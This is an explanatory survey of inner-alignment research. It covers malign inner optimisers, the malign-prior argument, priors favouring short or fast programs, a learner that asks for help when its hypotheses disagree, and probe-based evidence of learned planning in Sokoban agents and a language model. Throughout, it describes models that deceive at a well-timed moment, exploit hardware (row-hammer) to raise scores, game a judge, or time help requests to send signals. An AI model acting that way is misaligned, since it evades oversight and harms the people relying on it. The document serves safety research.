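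Hubinger would call such a program an optimiser whose objective varies from case to case, and he expects inspectors to understand it fairly easily because its rules are simple. He worries more about agents whose objective and optimisation keep changing each other, as seems to happen in humans. Barnett objected that with enough special cases, the "objective" explains no more than the program's source code does. If he is right, a detector that assumes a search with a single objective will miss some dangerous models.

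Researchers can study such failures without settling this. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines them without the assumptions about internal structure that Hubinger and colleagues made, and gives examples from trained systems, including some that did not use reinforcement learning.

### Harm through outputs and harm from being run

The models described so far all do harm through the outputs their developers gave them, such as movements or thruster settings. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of safe learning, calls harmful hypotheses of this sort *Cartesian daemons* ("daemon" is an older word for an inner optimiser). A *non-Cartesian daemon* does not keep to the intended inputs and outputs, and can do harm just by being run. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* mentions models that exploit security holes to reach the outside world, or that develop "row-hammer" attacks to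 raise their recorded score. In a row-hammer attack, a program accesses one part of a computer's memory so often that it changes the contents of neighbouring parts.

Suppose the company's judge-trainer tests a thousand candidate judges and keeps one. A Cartesian daemon among the 999 rejected judges does no harm as long as nobody acts on its scores, but a non-Cartesian daemon could already have done harm during the test. Demski proposes that people step through a system as it runs and mark the bad steps, which would also expose those people to a non-Cartesian daemon.

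However, all three of the company's learners may run on the same kind of hardware, so a memory attack could look much the same in the answerer as in the judge-trainer. A harmful answer and a harmful judge, by contrast, may have nothing visible in common. Demski's claim that malign optimisers look alike at every level is therefore easier to believe for non-Cartesian daemons.

Kosoy expects the two kinds of daemon to need different remedies. In the discussion of *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, she suggested that requiring agreement among many hypotheses could control Cartesian daemons, provided the learner starts from a good enough prior. She had no satisfactory solution for non-Cartesian ones. She mentioned homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it, but this might be too slow to use. An explainer of her work, *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on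 AGI safety*, describes dealing with non-Cartesian daemons as filling a loophole in her programme. The rest of the programme is to choose precise requirements for an AI algorithm and prove that the algorithm meets them, but a proof about a program's outputs does not cover what the program does to the machine it runs on.

### Dr Nefarious

Hubinger and colleagues divide alignment into two problems. *Outer alignment* means making the base objective match what the developers want, and *inner alignment* means making the mesa-objective match the base objective. An answerer that works out what the judge will score highly may be harmful, but only outer alignment has failed. The judge's score is the base objective, and it doesn't match what the company wants, which is true answers.

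John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued that many supposed inner failures are really outer ones. His example, in the discussion of *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, is a villain called Dr Nefarious, who wants to manipulate people through the models they use to predict him, and can do so without touching the models or sending them anything. If he intends to write a message that would persuade any reader to help him, then a model that accurately predicts what he will write will show that message to whoever asked. A prediction with no information about what he will write would be useless.

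The model now seems to contain a malign agent, its simulation of Dr Nefarious. But Wentworth points out that nobody can say what the model should have done. The only safe course is not to ask, yet people sometimes need the answer to make good decisions. He concludes that the problem lies in specifying what people want.

Wentworth also describes a Bayesian learner that gives some weight to a hypothesis containing a power-seeking agent. That agent and a villain in the real world each simulate the other and reach a bargain without communicating. The villain produces an agreed string of bits, which the hypothesis predicts perfectly. If the string has 20 bits and a rival hypothesis gives each bit a probability of one half, the malign hypothesis's weight relative to its rival grows by a factor of 2²⁰, about a million. In return, the agent uses its increased influence over the learner to help the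 villain. The learner has updated correctly, so Wentworth again blames the prior and objective that people gave it.

He argues more generally that an objective has no meaning apart from the data and the prior. If a developer trains an image classifier with "true" and "false" swapped in the error formula, the objective is plainly bad. Swapping the labels in the dataset has the same effect, so it should count as the same kind of mistake. Outer alignment must therefore cover the objective, the data and the prior together. If all three were right, the best-scoring model would be good by definition, and the only inner failure left would be a malign agent that exploits a search that stops before finding the best model. By this standard the red-door maze is an outer failure, because nothing in the training data showed that doors mattered and redness did not.

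Demski replied that a problem can be both inner and outer. His main objection was that Wentworth's scheme assumes *optimisation* in a strict sense, where the searcher has everything needed to score each candidate. Machine learning is usually *optimisation under uncertainty*. Developers want a model that does well on future data they do not have, so they use substitutes, such as the error on training data plus a penalty for complexity. They often stop training early and keep a model with a worse training score because they expect it to do better on new data. Blaming an imperfect search makes little sense when the developers do not want the best-scoring model.

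A learner under uncertainty has to fill in missing information through its prior or the tendencies of its training algorithm. According to Demski, inner optimisers arise in this step. Writing down a complete prior would turn the problem into strict optimisation, but this is rarely practical, and the prior might itself favour malign hypotheses. Demski also thinks these failures need different tools from ordinary statistical ones, because a low error rate does not protect against one well-timed error.

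Wentworth answered that when a problem is both outer and inner, people have to solve the outer part anyway, and doing so also fixes the inner part. Both men thought it might be possible to separate what a system values from how it handles uncertainty, and to place inner optimisers on the uncertainty side, though Wentworth was still not convinced that "optimisation under uncertainty" described that side well. Another participant wanted a third category, defence against adversaries, because even imagining an adversary could let it influence the system. They suggested using interpretability tools to notice when a system in training imagines a dangerous intelligence.

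The dispute affects what a detector is for. If Wentworth is right, a malign agent found in a model usually results from a problem with the objective, data or prior. Deleting the agent leaves that problem in place, so another may appear. The company's answerer, judge and judge-trainer have different objectives and data, so an explanation of what went wrong in one might not apply to the others.

If Demski is right, inspectors need to look for malign optimisers directly, since low average error will not rule them out. Sharing knowledge between levels would also be more promising, because if the company trains its three learners by similar methods, they may fill gaps in their information in similar ways and be vulnerable to similar kinds of malign optimiser.

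Wentworth's argument works well for Dr Nefarious, where nobody knows what a good answer would be. It is less useful for the maze, where the developers know they want doors but have not ruled out every other objective that fits the data. Nobody can expect to do that in a complicated task. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists a misspecified reward and a hidden optimiser as separate reasons why a model that scores well in training might later act unsafely.

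### Malign by whose standard?

Barnett first describes the lunar lander as "mistaken" about where the landing pad is, but then points out that this treats it too much like a person. The program located the red ground correctly, but its developers did not want it to go there. If they had wanted to explore red craters, the same three rules would have succeeded without any change to the program.

Other definitions of dangerous AI also depend on what people intend. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, counts an AI as having "gone rogue" when it seeks power in certain ways that neither its user nor its designer intended. Two copies of the same program could therefore differ in whether they have gone rogue. Kosoy's distinction depends on which inputs and outputs the designers intended, and pseudo-alignment depends on the base objective people used to train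 the model.

Inspecting a model's internals can show whether it searches, what objective it represents and whether it has a model of its own training. These findings can be strong evidence of danger, but they cannot define malignity, because a purely structural test must classify two identical programs the same way, even when only one does what its users want.

The company might run into this problem when it shares findings between levels. It could train a *tester* to find bad answers that the judge scores too highly, so that engineers can repair the judge. Internally, the tester might closely resemble an answerer that has learned to exploit the judge's errors. A detector trained on bad answerers would then wrongly flag the tester, unless the detector was also given information about the tester's purpose.

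## Whether malign hypotheses can be excluded in advance

Developers would not have to recognise malign hypotheses if they had a way of training models that never produced one. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski gives a four-step argument for why this is hard:

1. A rich space of hypotheses contains malign optimisers, even if they make up a tiny fraction of it.
2. A powerful search keeps only the hypotheses that score very well.
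3. Some of the malign optimisers score very well.
4. The search may therefore select one of them.

Suppose the company's training process searches a billion possible answerers, of which 1,000 are malign. If ten of the malign ones are among the hundred best scorers, and training picks one of those hundred at random, the chance of a malign answerer is 10 per cent, even though only one in a million of all the answerers is malign. To block the argument, someone has to show that malign hypotheses are rare among the high scorers, or find a way to use high scorers without trusting any one of them.

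Demski wrote the argument partly because he thought people were objecting to the wrong one. One person he spoke to believed that the concern about inner optimisers didn't apply to models trained only to predict, because the usual comparison with evolution involves animals selected for pursuing goals. The four steps of Demski's argument don't depend on that comparison. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) also counts next-word prediction among the tasks that can produce an inner optimiser.

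In the comments on the post, one reader objected that "we can't rule it out" is a poor reason to worry about anything. Demski conceded that he had oversold this part. He was concerned because such models are in the search space and would score well, so he saw no reason to expect training to miss them. Another commenter pointed out that we do know something about what training finds. For example, everyone would be astonished if an agent trained to play Pac-Man did nothing but calculate digits of π. But the commenter also thought that almost any training procedure rewards internal search to some extent, so this knowledge doesn't defeat Demski's argument.

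### Preferring short hypotheses

In Demski's experience, most people's first idea is to prefer simple models more strongly. A benign hypothesis only has to predict the world, while a malign optimiser also needs a goal and a way of planning, and a deceptive one has to work out when to stop behaving well. If these extras always made the description longer, a strong enough preference for short descriptions would exclude malign optimisers.

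Demski replies that nobody knows how to show that they do. A hypothesis that predicts a world with agents in it already needs some description of agents. The company's judge, for example, has to predict how people will rate answers, so it probably represents people's goals and how they pursue them. A malign judge could reuse that representation. If the task is as rich as predicting text, the hypothesis may already describe AI training too, so even deception might require little extra description.

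Suppose, for illustration, that the malign version of a hypothesis needs 500 more bits than the benign one because it has to describe a goal and a planner from scratch. A prior that halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit would then favour the benign version by a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰, which effectively excludes the malign one. If the benign version already contains a planner, and 20 bits are enough to point that planner at a bad goal, the factor falls to about a million. But there are also about a million different 20-bit strings, so if most of them pointed the planner at some bad goal, the malign versions together would weigh about as much as the benign one.

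Demski thinks it possible that a short piece of added code could turn any hypothesis into a malign one. If so, benign and malign hypotheses never differ much in length. One commenter asked whether a deceptive model wouldn't still need extra resources to keep track of two goals at once. Demski answered that any system doing a complex task in a complex environment needs most of those resources anyway.

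Even a very good prior would not be enough to exclude malign hypotheses. Occam's razor gives us reason to expect the true hypothesis to be among the shortest that fit the data, but not necessarily the shortest. A prior can also be close to ideal for prediction and still be unsafe for making decisions, since one well-timed error may do serious harm.

### The malign prior argument

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that this problem affects even the idealised learner that weighs all possible programs. That learner starts from the *Solomonoff prior*, which gives each program a weight that depends only on its length. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops the argument in more detail, using roughly five premises.

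The first is that a short program can simulate a whole universe. To predict what someone will type next, a program could simulate that person, the Earth, or the entire universe from its beginning. Simulating the universe takes vastly longer, but this prior doesn't penalise running time, and the universe's starting conditions may be simpler to describe than the Earth's. The program would still have to pick out the person's typing, which could take many bits. A program could also simulate a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours.

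Second, some simple universes produce agents. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. He estimates 4 bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a way of reading output from a cell. Allowing for error, he puts the total between 10 and 1,000 bytes. The 8-byte figure is a guess, because nobody has shown that a pattern that small would lead to intelligent life.

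Third, those agents would have a reason to influence the prior. They could work out that their universe is one of the programs in it. They could control a simple program's predictions by controlling a cell that the program would read, and so influence anyone who used the prior to make decisions. They might use this influence to gain resources in other universes or to spread their values there.

The fourth premise is that the agents could predict well where it mattered to them. No agent can predict well in every possible universe, but these agents can ignore most of them. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours theirs, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By concentrating on the important decisions in those universes, the agents gain a factor of between 10⁹ and 10¹², equivalent to shortening their program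 by 30 to 40 bits.

Finally, the competing hypotheses are long too. Xu estimates that by the time anyone uses the prior for an important decision, the surviving hypotheses must account for at least a megabyte of observations. The few hundred bytes needed to specify an extra universe are small by comparison. He concludes that such agents probably control a non-trivial share of the prediction.

Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then starts to lie need not be longer than one that goes on predicting correctly, because it contains no instruction to lie. The agents inside it decide to lie, and their decision follows from the rules of their universe, which the program already includes. Agents with different goals might not cancel each other out, because each extra bit halves a universe's weight, so one simple universe might dominate any particular decision.

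Xu also imagines a programming language that makes ordinary commands very long but has one command that runs normal Python code. The shortest way to write almost any complicated program is to use that command. Any safety rules built into the outer language would not apply to the Python code. The start of a program can define the language for the rest of it, so in a learner with many levels, a restriction at the highest level may not constrain what a lower level learns.

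#### Objections and revisions

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) discusses two well-known problems with the Solomonoff prior. The prior depends on which universal machine runs the programs, and it can't be computed. The second is also a problem for Christiano's argument. If the agents live in a computable universe, they can't calculate the prior they hope to influence or simulate anyone who uses it exactly. They would have to look for people using a computable substitute. But people who want answers in a reasonable time would choose a substitute that favours fast programs, and a program that first has to run a whole universe is extremely slow. So the agents might have influence over the exact prior, which nobody can use, but very little over anything that people do use. A defender can reply that manipulators often need only a rough model of their target, though it is unclear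 whether that would be enough here.

David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks the argument doesn't really depend on Solomonoff induction. In his example, humanity has a superintelligent oracle that always tries to give its honest best prediction. During a crisis with neighbouring aliens, people ask it whether their president would later approve more of war or of concessions. By any normal calculation the answer is war. But the oracle considers that it may be in a simulation. If it is, whoever runs the simulation can decide what happens next, and therefore which prediction will be correct. An honest predictor with no bad goal of its own could therefore give an answer that somebody else had arranged.

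Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, was initially sceptical of the argument. He thought that if Solomonoff induction reasons correctly and gives serious weight to the hypothesis that it is in a simulation, then people should too, and nobody is attacking anything. He partly changed his mind because Solomonoff induction does not assume that it is running on a computer. Under its assumptions, its observations could just as well come from the middle of a star, so the ordinary hypothesis needs bits to specify that they come from a sensor on an inhabited planet. The simulation hypothesis needs fewer bits for this, because simulators who care only about influencing decision-makers would simulate inhabited planets anyway. Wyeth doesn't know whether this saving exceeds the bits needed to describe the simulators' universe.

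He also says the simulators' universe would need to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and have enough computing power for a great many simulations, and its inhabitants would need to care about influencing other universes. Each time an important moment passes without interference, the simulation hypothesis loses weight, although this could take many years. He guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice, and he isn't sure the question matters for alignment.

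One commenter on Wyeth's post suggested avoiding the problem by considering only programs below a certain length and running time. Such a learner's total error exceeds that of any efficient predictor in the set by at most the number of bits needed to describe that predictor. Another commenter replied that a bound on total error doesn't exclude a hypothesis that predicts well until a critical moment. Suppose the bound is 1,000 bits. Giving a probability of one in a thousand to what actually happens adds about 10 bits of error, so the learner could make a hundred such mistakes and stay within the bound, even though one might be enough for a malign hypothesis to succeed.

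It is also unclear how much this applies to neural networks. A participant in the discussion of *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* thought that neural network training could favour malign models even if the Solomonoff prior did not, and doubted that the question of whether the prior favours them was closely related to the question of whether training does.

### Preferring fast hypotheses

Search and planning take time, and so does simulating a universe. Perhaps a preference for fast programs would leave no room for them.

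One way to make this exact is to ask for the *minimal circuit*, the smallest network of logic gates that does the task. Such a circuit uses each gate once, so its size limits the total computation. The hope is that the smallest circuit would resemble a lookup table, which stores an answer for every input and does no planning, but lookup tables are enormous. A table for adding two 20-bit numbers needs about a trillion entries, while a circuit that carries digits in the usual way needs about a hundred gates. Demski points out that textbook AI algorithms mostly exist to avoid exponentially long calculations like this, so we should expect minimal circuits to contain sophisticated algorithms wherever these exist. Hubinger and Kosoy have each proposed a counterexample to the idea that minimal circuits are safe. Demski treats neither as conclusive, since other researchers might choose different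 definitions or assumptions.

*Levin complexity* combines length and speed. It adds the length of a program in bits to the logarithm of its running time, so a program that takes twice as long pays the same penalty as one that is a bit longer. Demski considers a version in which we can adjust how heavily time counts:

score = length + c × log₂(running time)

Lower scores are better, and c = 1 gives ordinary Levin complexity. Suppose one program does a task mostly from memory and another does it by searching:

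| Program | Length | Steps | Score with c = 1 | Score with c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | 130 bits | 2¹⁰ | 140 | 150 |
| Searching | 100 bits | 2³⁰ | 130 | 160 |

With c = 1, the searching program scores 10 bits better than the other program, which makes it about a thousand times as likely under a prior based on these scores. With c = 2, it scores 10 bits worse, and at c = 1.5 the two scores are equal. So developers could in principle penalise running time heavily enough to rule out any given search.

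Demski sees two problems with this. A person needs at most a roughly fixed amount of brain activity to produce each word or action, so their total running time grows only in proportion to their output. Any program's running time must grow at least in proportion to its output. A penalty on how fast running time grows therefore can't exclude something as intelligent as a human without excluding every useful program.

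The other problem is that a malign program can spread its computation over many outputs. Suppose it needs 2³⁰ steps, about a billion, to work out the right moment to do harm. An AI system that controls traffic might produce a million outputs fairly quickly. The program could do about a thousand extra steps with each output and finish the calculation without ever being noticeably slow. Penalising running time more heavily would only delay the harm.

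A speed penalty might even make inner optimisers more likely. Some people have argued that a program short of time benefits more from being selective about what it computes, which favours programs organised around goals over ones that simply simulate physics. Demski didn't think anyone knew enough to judge. A commenter also worried that even if some speed limit does exclude inner optimisers, the models that meet it may be too weak to compete.

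### Asking for help when hypotheses disagree

Short and fast hypotheses may still be malign, so another approach is to avoid relying on any single hypothesis. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a learner that imitates a person (the demonstrator) and asks that person for help when its leading hypotheses disagree.

The learner keeps a weighted collection of models of the demonstrator. At each step it takes the leading models seriously and ignores the rest. A model counts as leading if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every heavier model. For each possible action, the learner then uses the lowest probability that any leading model gives to it:

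P(learner takes action a) = minimum over leading models m of m(a)

P(learner asks for help) = 1 − the sum of these probabilities over all actions

Suppose the learner imitates a doctor, and one model gives a probability of 0.7 that she recommends rest and 0.3 that she recommends a hospital visit. A second model gives 0.5 for each. The learner takes each action with the lower of the two probabilities, so it recommends rest with probability 0.5 and a hospital visit with probability 0.3, and asks the doctor the remaining 20 per cent of the time. If the second model is instead malign and gives a probability of 1 to a lethal dose, which the first model gives a probability of zero, then no action has a positive probability under both models, and the learner always asks the doctor. A malign model can therefore stop the learner from acting on its own, but as long as the true model of the doctor is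 among the leaders, the learner never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the doctor would.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays among the leaders for all time with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, the probability is at least 99.9 per cent. They also prove that requests for help become rarer over time, and that events that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remain unlikely with the learner in charge.

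In their toy example, an employee of a travel agency recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, and the learner chooses among about half a million models of her. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, no client quit, and the learner asked for help an average of 487 times per run. Clients needed a recommendation at about three eighths of the steps, and the learner asked for help at about 4 per cent of those.

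The general guarantee on requests is far weaker. It limits the sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking, and with two possible actions and the values of w and α above, the limit is about 5 × 10³⁴. No real system would run long enough for that limit to be informative. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be loose, that the true demonstrator has to be among the models, which is often unrealistic, and that they have no general advice on estimating w.

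#### Demski's objections and Cohen's replies

Cohen presented the result to alignment researchers in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* as a limit on what inner optimisers could achieve, but Demski was much less hopeful.

One difficulty is that applying the method to neural networks might mean training a hundred of them, which takes a hundred times as much computing as training one. Demski suggests that if a training method produces a safe model 10 per cent of the time, about ten models would give a high chance of including a safe one. Ten independent runs would include one with a probability of 65 per cent, and reaching 99 per cent would take 44 runs. But the runs probably aren't independent, because a training method that tends to produce malign models may do so nearly every time.

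Cohen replied that most of the work in learning lies in finding good hypotheses, and that a learner has to consider many to find one. His method only requires keeping the runners-up. Demski answered that this is true of an ideal Bayesian learner, but that gradient descent follows a single path, and earlier versions of the same network would be too similar to the final one for their agreement to mean much. Cohen thought that researchers should try to extract a varied set of hypotheses from neural networks before giving up on the idea.

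Demski also doubted that a good hypothesis would always stay among the leaders. Suppose the learner is imitating someone called Sally. A benign hypothesis happens to be right about her views on flowers, and a malign one about her views on butter. If butter unexpectedly becomes important in Sally's life, the benign hypothesis may lose so much weight that the learner stops considering it. Once all the leaders are malign, they can agree on a harmful answer. Cohen responded that there should be benign and malign versions of both hypotheses, so this kind of luck doesn't favour the malign ones. He accepted that a practical method of generating hypotheses might miss the benign version.

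Demski thought the decisive objection was that malign hypotheses can control when the learner asks for help. In a self-driving car, they could trigger a request just when the driver needed to swerve. Cohen pointed out that the learner imitates what the person would do if called on at that moment. An unprepared driver would crash, so a learner imitating one would crash too, whether or not it asked. He suggested alerting the driver a few seconds in advance, so that the learner imitates someone who is ready.

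Demski still thought that malign hypotheses could use the timing of requests to send signals to the outside world, and that a sufficiently intelligent adversary could exploit this. Cohen replied that a malign hypothesis can do this only once, because its wrong prediction eliminates it. Choosing one moment out of a million conveys about 20 bits, which he didn't believe was enough to cause a catastrophe. Demski wasn't persuaded. They were partly applying different standards, since Cohen was estimating how likely an attack was to succeed and Demski wanted a system with no such channel.

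Participants in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* identified another number that matters. One of them sketched a simpler rule for a predictable person who chooses between two answers. Suppose that malign hypotheses have a combined weight of at most ε and the true one has a weight of at least δ. The learner gives the more heavily supported answer if it leads by more than ε, or if all the hypotheses that still fit the data agree on it, and otherwise asks. The number of requests is then roughly:

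log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ

If ε is 1 per cent and δ is 0.01 per cent, the learner asks about 107 times, which is easily manageable. But another participant thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. That would follow if the malign hypotheses were just 100 bits shorter than the true one, a tiny difference between models that might each take a trillion bits to describe. Cohen guessed that the true model is shorter, because a malign model has to compute the truth and also when to depart from it. The argument therefore still depends on the question about description length that Demski says nobody can answer. Agreement between hypotheses makes a wrong answer to that question less harmful, but an answer is still needed.

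The method may also be harder to use at higher levels of learning. The company's answerer could ask a doctor about a single question, but the judge-trainer would have to ask someone to build or assess an entire judge. Each request takes far more work, so there are fewer chances to eliminate bad hypotheses.

### Inductive bias and training dynamics

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to show that malign hypotheses can be excluded in advance. They propose a system that estimates the probability of statements and is never rewarded for the consequences of its predictions. A guardrail uses the same predictor to estimate how much harm each answer might do, and withholds the answer if the estimate is too high. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, or make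 very large errors.

Their main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

The definition of R groups predictors by their training scores. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, before training has favoured some over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

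This addresses the gap in Demski's four steps because it concerns how rare dangerous models are among those with similar scores. It also covers inner optimisers without defining them, since a harmful pattern of errors counts the same whatever produces it. But Bengio and colleagues argue that C and R are small without measuring either. They say R is small because harmful plans need many coordinated errors, and C is small because training contains no signal about consequences. Demski suggests that a short piece of code could make any hypothesis malign, which would be a reason to expect a larger R. If 20 bits were enough, and the starting distribution favoured simple models, R might be nearer one in a million than one in a trillion.

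The theorem also measures danger against the exact Bayesian answer, and Bengio and colleagues assume that a predictor giving that answer would be safe behind the guardrail. Christiano's argument is a reason to question this assumption, because it concerns a prior that leads to harmful predictions even when the learner makes no mistakes. Bengio and colleagues leave aside cases where someone has engineered the prior or the data to cause harm. They have also not yet built the system, and have only set out requirements for the step that turns raw text into suitably labelled statements.

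*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) is more pessimistic. In its mathematical model, catastrophic outcomes remain possible under a wide class of alignment tests, even when researchers can enforce strong guarantees. In one illustration, a restaurant's objective correctly values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but the best-scoring option still sacrifices satisfaction completely because of the trade-offs that are physically possible. The paper notes evidence that trained models tend towards simple functions but leaves adding this tendency to its mathematical model for future work, so it doesn't show how likely such outcomes are in ordinary training.

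According to AISI's learning-theory agenda, a network's inductive biases come from the optimiser, the architecture, the order of the data and how the system divides text into pieces. Runs with the same architecture can reach quite different solutions, and some may develop deceptive tendencies while others don't. AISI asks which choices push training towards helpful or deceptive behaviour, and whether a few measurable quantities could show where a run is heading while there is still time to intervene.

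Neither this agenda nor the work of 2026 contains a result that rules out hidden optimisers in a large neural network trained in the usual way. AISI lists several of the necessary steps as questions on which it knows of no earlier work. One is whether training passes through distinct phases, some with inner objectives and some without. Another is whether researchers could reconstruct a model's possible objectives from saved copies of the network, its gradients and its training data. AISI also asks how much they would need to record during training to do this.

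## What inner search looks like in trained networks

Researchers cannot yet rule out inner optimisers in advance, but they can look for them inside trained networks. The best evidence comes from networks that seem to have learned something like a search procedure, although their designers didn't build one in.

Researchers usually start with a probe that reads planned moves or words from a network's internal activity. A successful probe is weak evidence by itself, because it might be reading something that only correlates with its target. NicholasKees and janus discuss probes that read "king safety" from the chess program AlphaZero. Such a probe might instead be detecting how many pieces are left on the board, which tends to go along with king safety. So the next step is to change the activity that the probe reads and see whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

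### An agent that plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent built on DRC, a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the grid, and it runs through all three layers three times before each move. It learned by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of the game. Earlier work had shown that the agent solved more levels if researchers made it wait before its first move, which suggested planning but didn't prove it.

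Bush and colleagues trained two kinds of probe to make predictions about each square. One predicted which way the next box to leave the square would go, or that no box would leave it again. The other predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Each probe received only one layer's 32 numbers for one square, but predicted far better than probes given the board itself.

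Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, its routes predicted its later actions steadily better.

To test whether the agent used these routes, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. The agent took the short route when they didn't intervene. They then added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the direction for the long route's first step to that route's first square. As a control, they repeated this with directions from random probes. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route.

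| Layer changed | Long walk, trained probe | Long walk, random probe | Long push, trained probe | Long push, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for walking are strong at every layer. The results for pushing are convincing at the third layer but much less so at the first, where random changes also worked nearly a third of the time. The evidence that the agent evaluates its routes is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples in which a route visibly changes.

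In 2024, Jenner and colleagues found evidence that the network in the chess program Leela looks ahead. Bush and colleagues point out that the study did not examine whether the network could plan more generally.

### Having a plan and searching for one

A network can represent a plan without having compared it with others. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best.

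Their 1.29-million-parameter DRC agent clearly had plans. A probe could predict at least 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps ahead. When they changed the activity it read to send a box in a new direction, the box moved that way 49 per cent of the time. This rose to 82 per cent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously trapping the box. A probe for the agent's own movements also predicted fairly well, scoring 72 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure, but changing the activity it read altered the agent's actions only 7 per cent of the time. Most of what that probe picked up apparently did not drive the agent.

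The agent also sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, although every step reduced its reward slightly. Its plans improved about 60 per cent faster per step during these circles than at comparable times. Forcing it to wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. It seems to have learned to circle to give itself more time to compute.

But Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't find any representation of how good each plan was. The benefit of extra time also didn't correspond to how much work A*, a textbook search algorithm, needed for the same level. They concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the network did not search by comparing the values of several plans.

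In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reversed this conclusion by examining the network's weights. They went through all 96 of the network's channels, each of which holds one number per square, and identified 59 as carrying planned routes. For example, high activity in a "right" channel at some square means that a box there will go right. Erasing what these 59 channels carried over from the previous step cut the rate of solved levels by 58 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10 per cent. The difference is not just due to the number of channels, because erasing a random 37 of the route channels cut the rate by 41 per cent.

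The weights between the channels show how a plan forms:

1. The network places short pieces of route next to boxes and targets.
2. A set of weights extends each piece by one square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. Other weights turn a corner, but more weakly, so routes tend to go straight until something blocks them.
3. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked route and weakens it. Another route can then take over.
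4. Where two routes want the same box to go in different directions, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the third step by forcing the negative activity to be positive. The neighbouring piece of route then survived in 85 per cent of cases in the channels for distant moves. They tested the fourth step on a level with two equally good routes. Both routes were active at first, but one soon eliminated the other. When the researchers removed the weights connecting the two directions, both stayed active. The network can therefore hold competing options at the same time, which the 2024 study had not found.

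It is less clear what the network compares when it chooses a route. The training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, so a good evaluation would prefer short routes. The researchers wrote two unfinished routes into the network's internal state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one still had two, it chose the shorter. Routes normally grow at a steady rate, so the shortest one usually connects first, and the network gets the benefit of preferring short routes without representing their length.

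Taufeeque and colleagues claim on this basis that agentic inner optimisers exist. Whether they are right depends on how strictly one reads the 2019 definition, which requires a search and an explicitly represented objective. The network is a good example of learned search, since it generates options, eliminates some and selects among the rest. It is a rather borderline example of an explicit objective, because it has channels that mark the targets but no separate score for a finished plan, and its preference for short routes exists only in the way routes grow.

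Their explanation is also incomplete. They could not interpret 21 of the channels, and they don't know how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving the agent by a single square can change which plan wins, for no apparent reason. However, the explanation let them repair some failures. The agent could only solve zigzag levels up to 15 squares wide, because activity faded along long routes. Multiplying the weights that update the network's internal state by 1.2 let it solve them up to 25 squares wide.

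The competition between routes appeared very early in training. The weights responsible for it reached their final pattern after about 19 million of 2 billion steps, then grew larger without changing pattern. This is a small example of the kind of distinct training phase raised in AISI's agenda, although it involves the mechanism for choosing a plan rather than a change of objective.

### Planning ahead in language models

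A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that their model Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing a rhyming line, settled on the last word early and wrote towards it, rather than picking it at the last moment. Given a line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) recounts that when the researchers suppressed the model's internal features for "rabbit", the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead. The model's plan for the last word had affected the words leading up to it.

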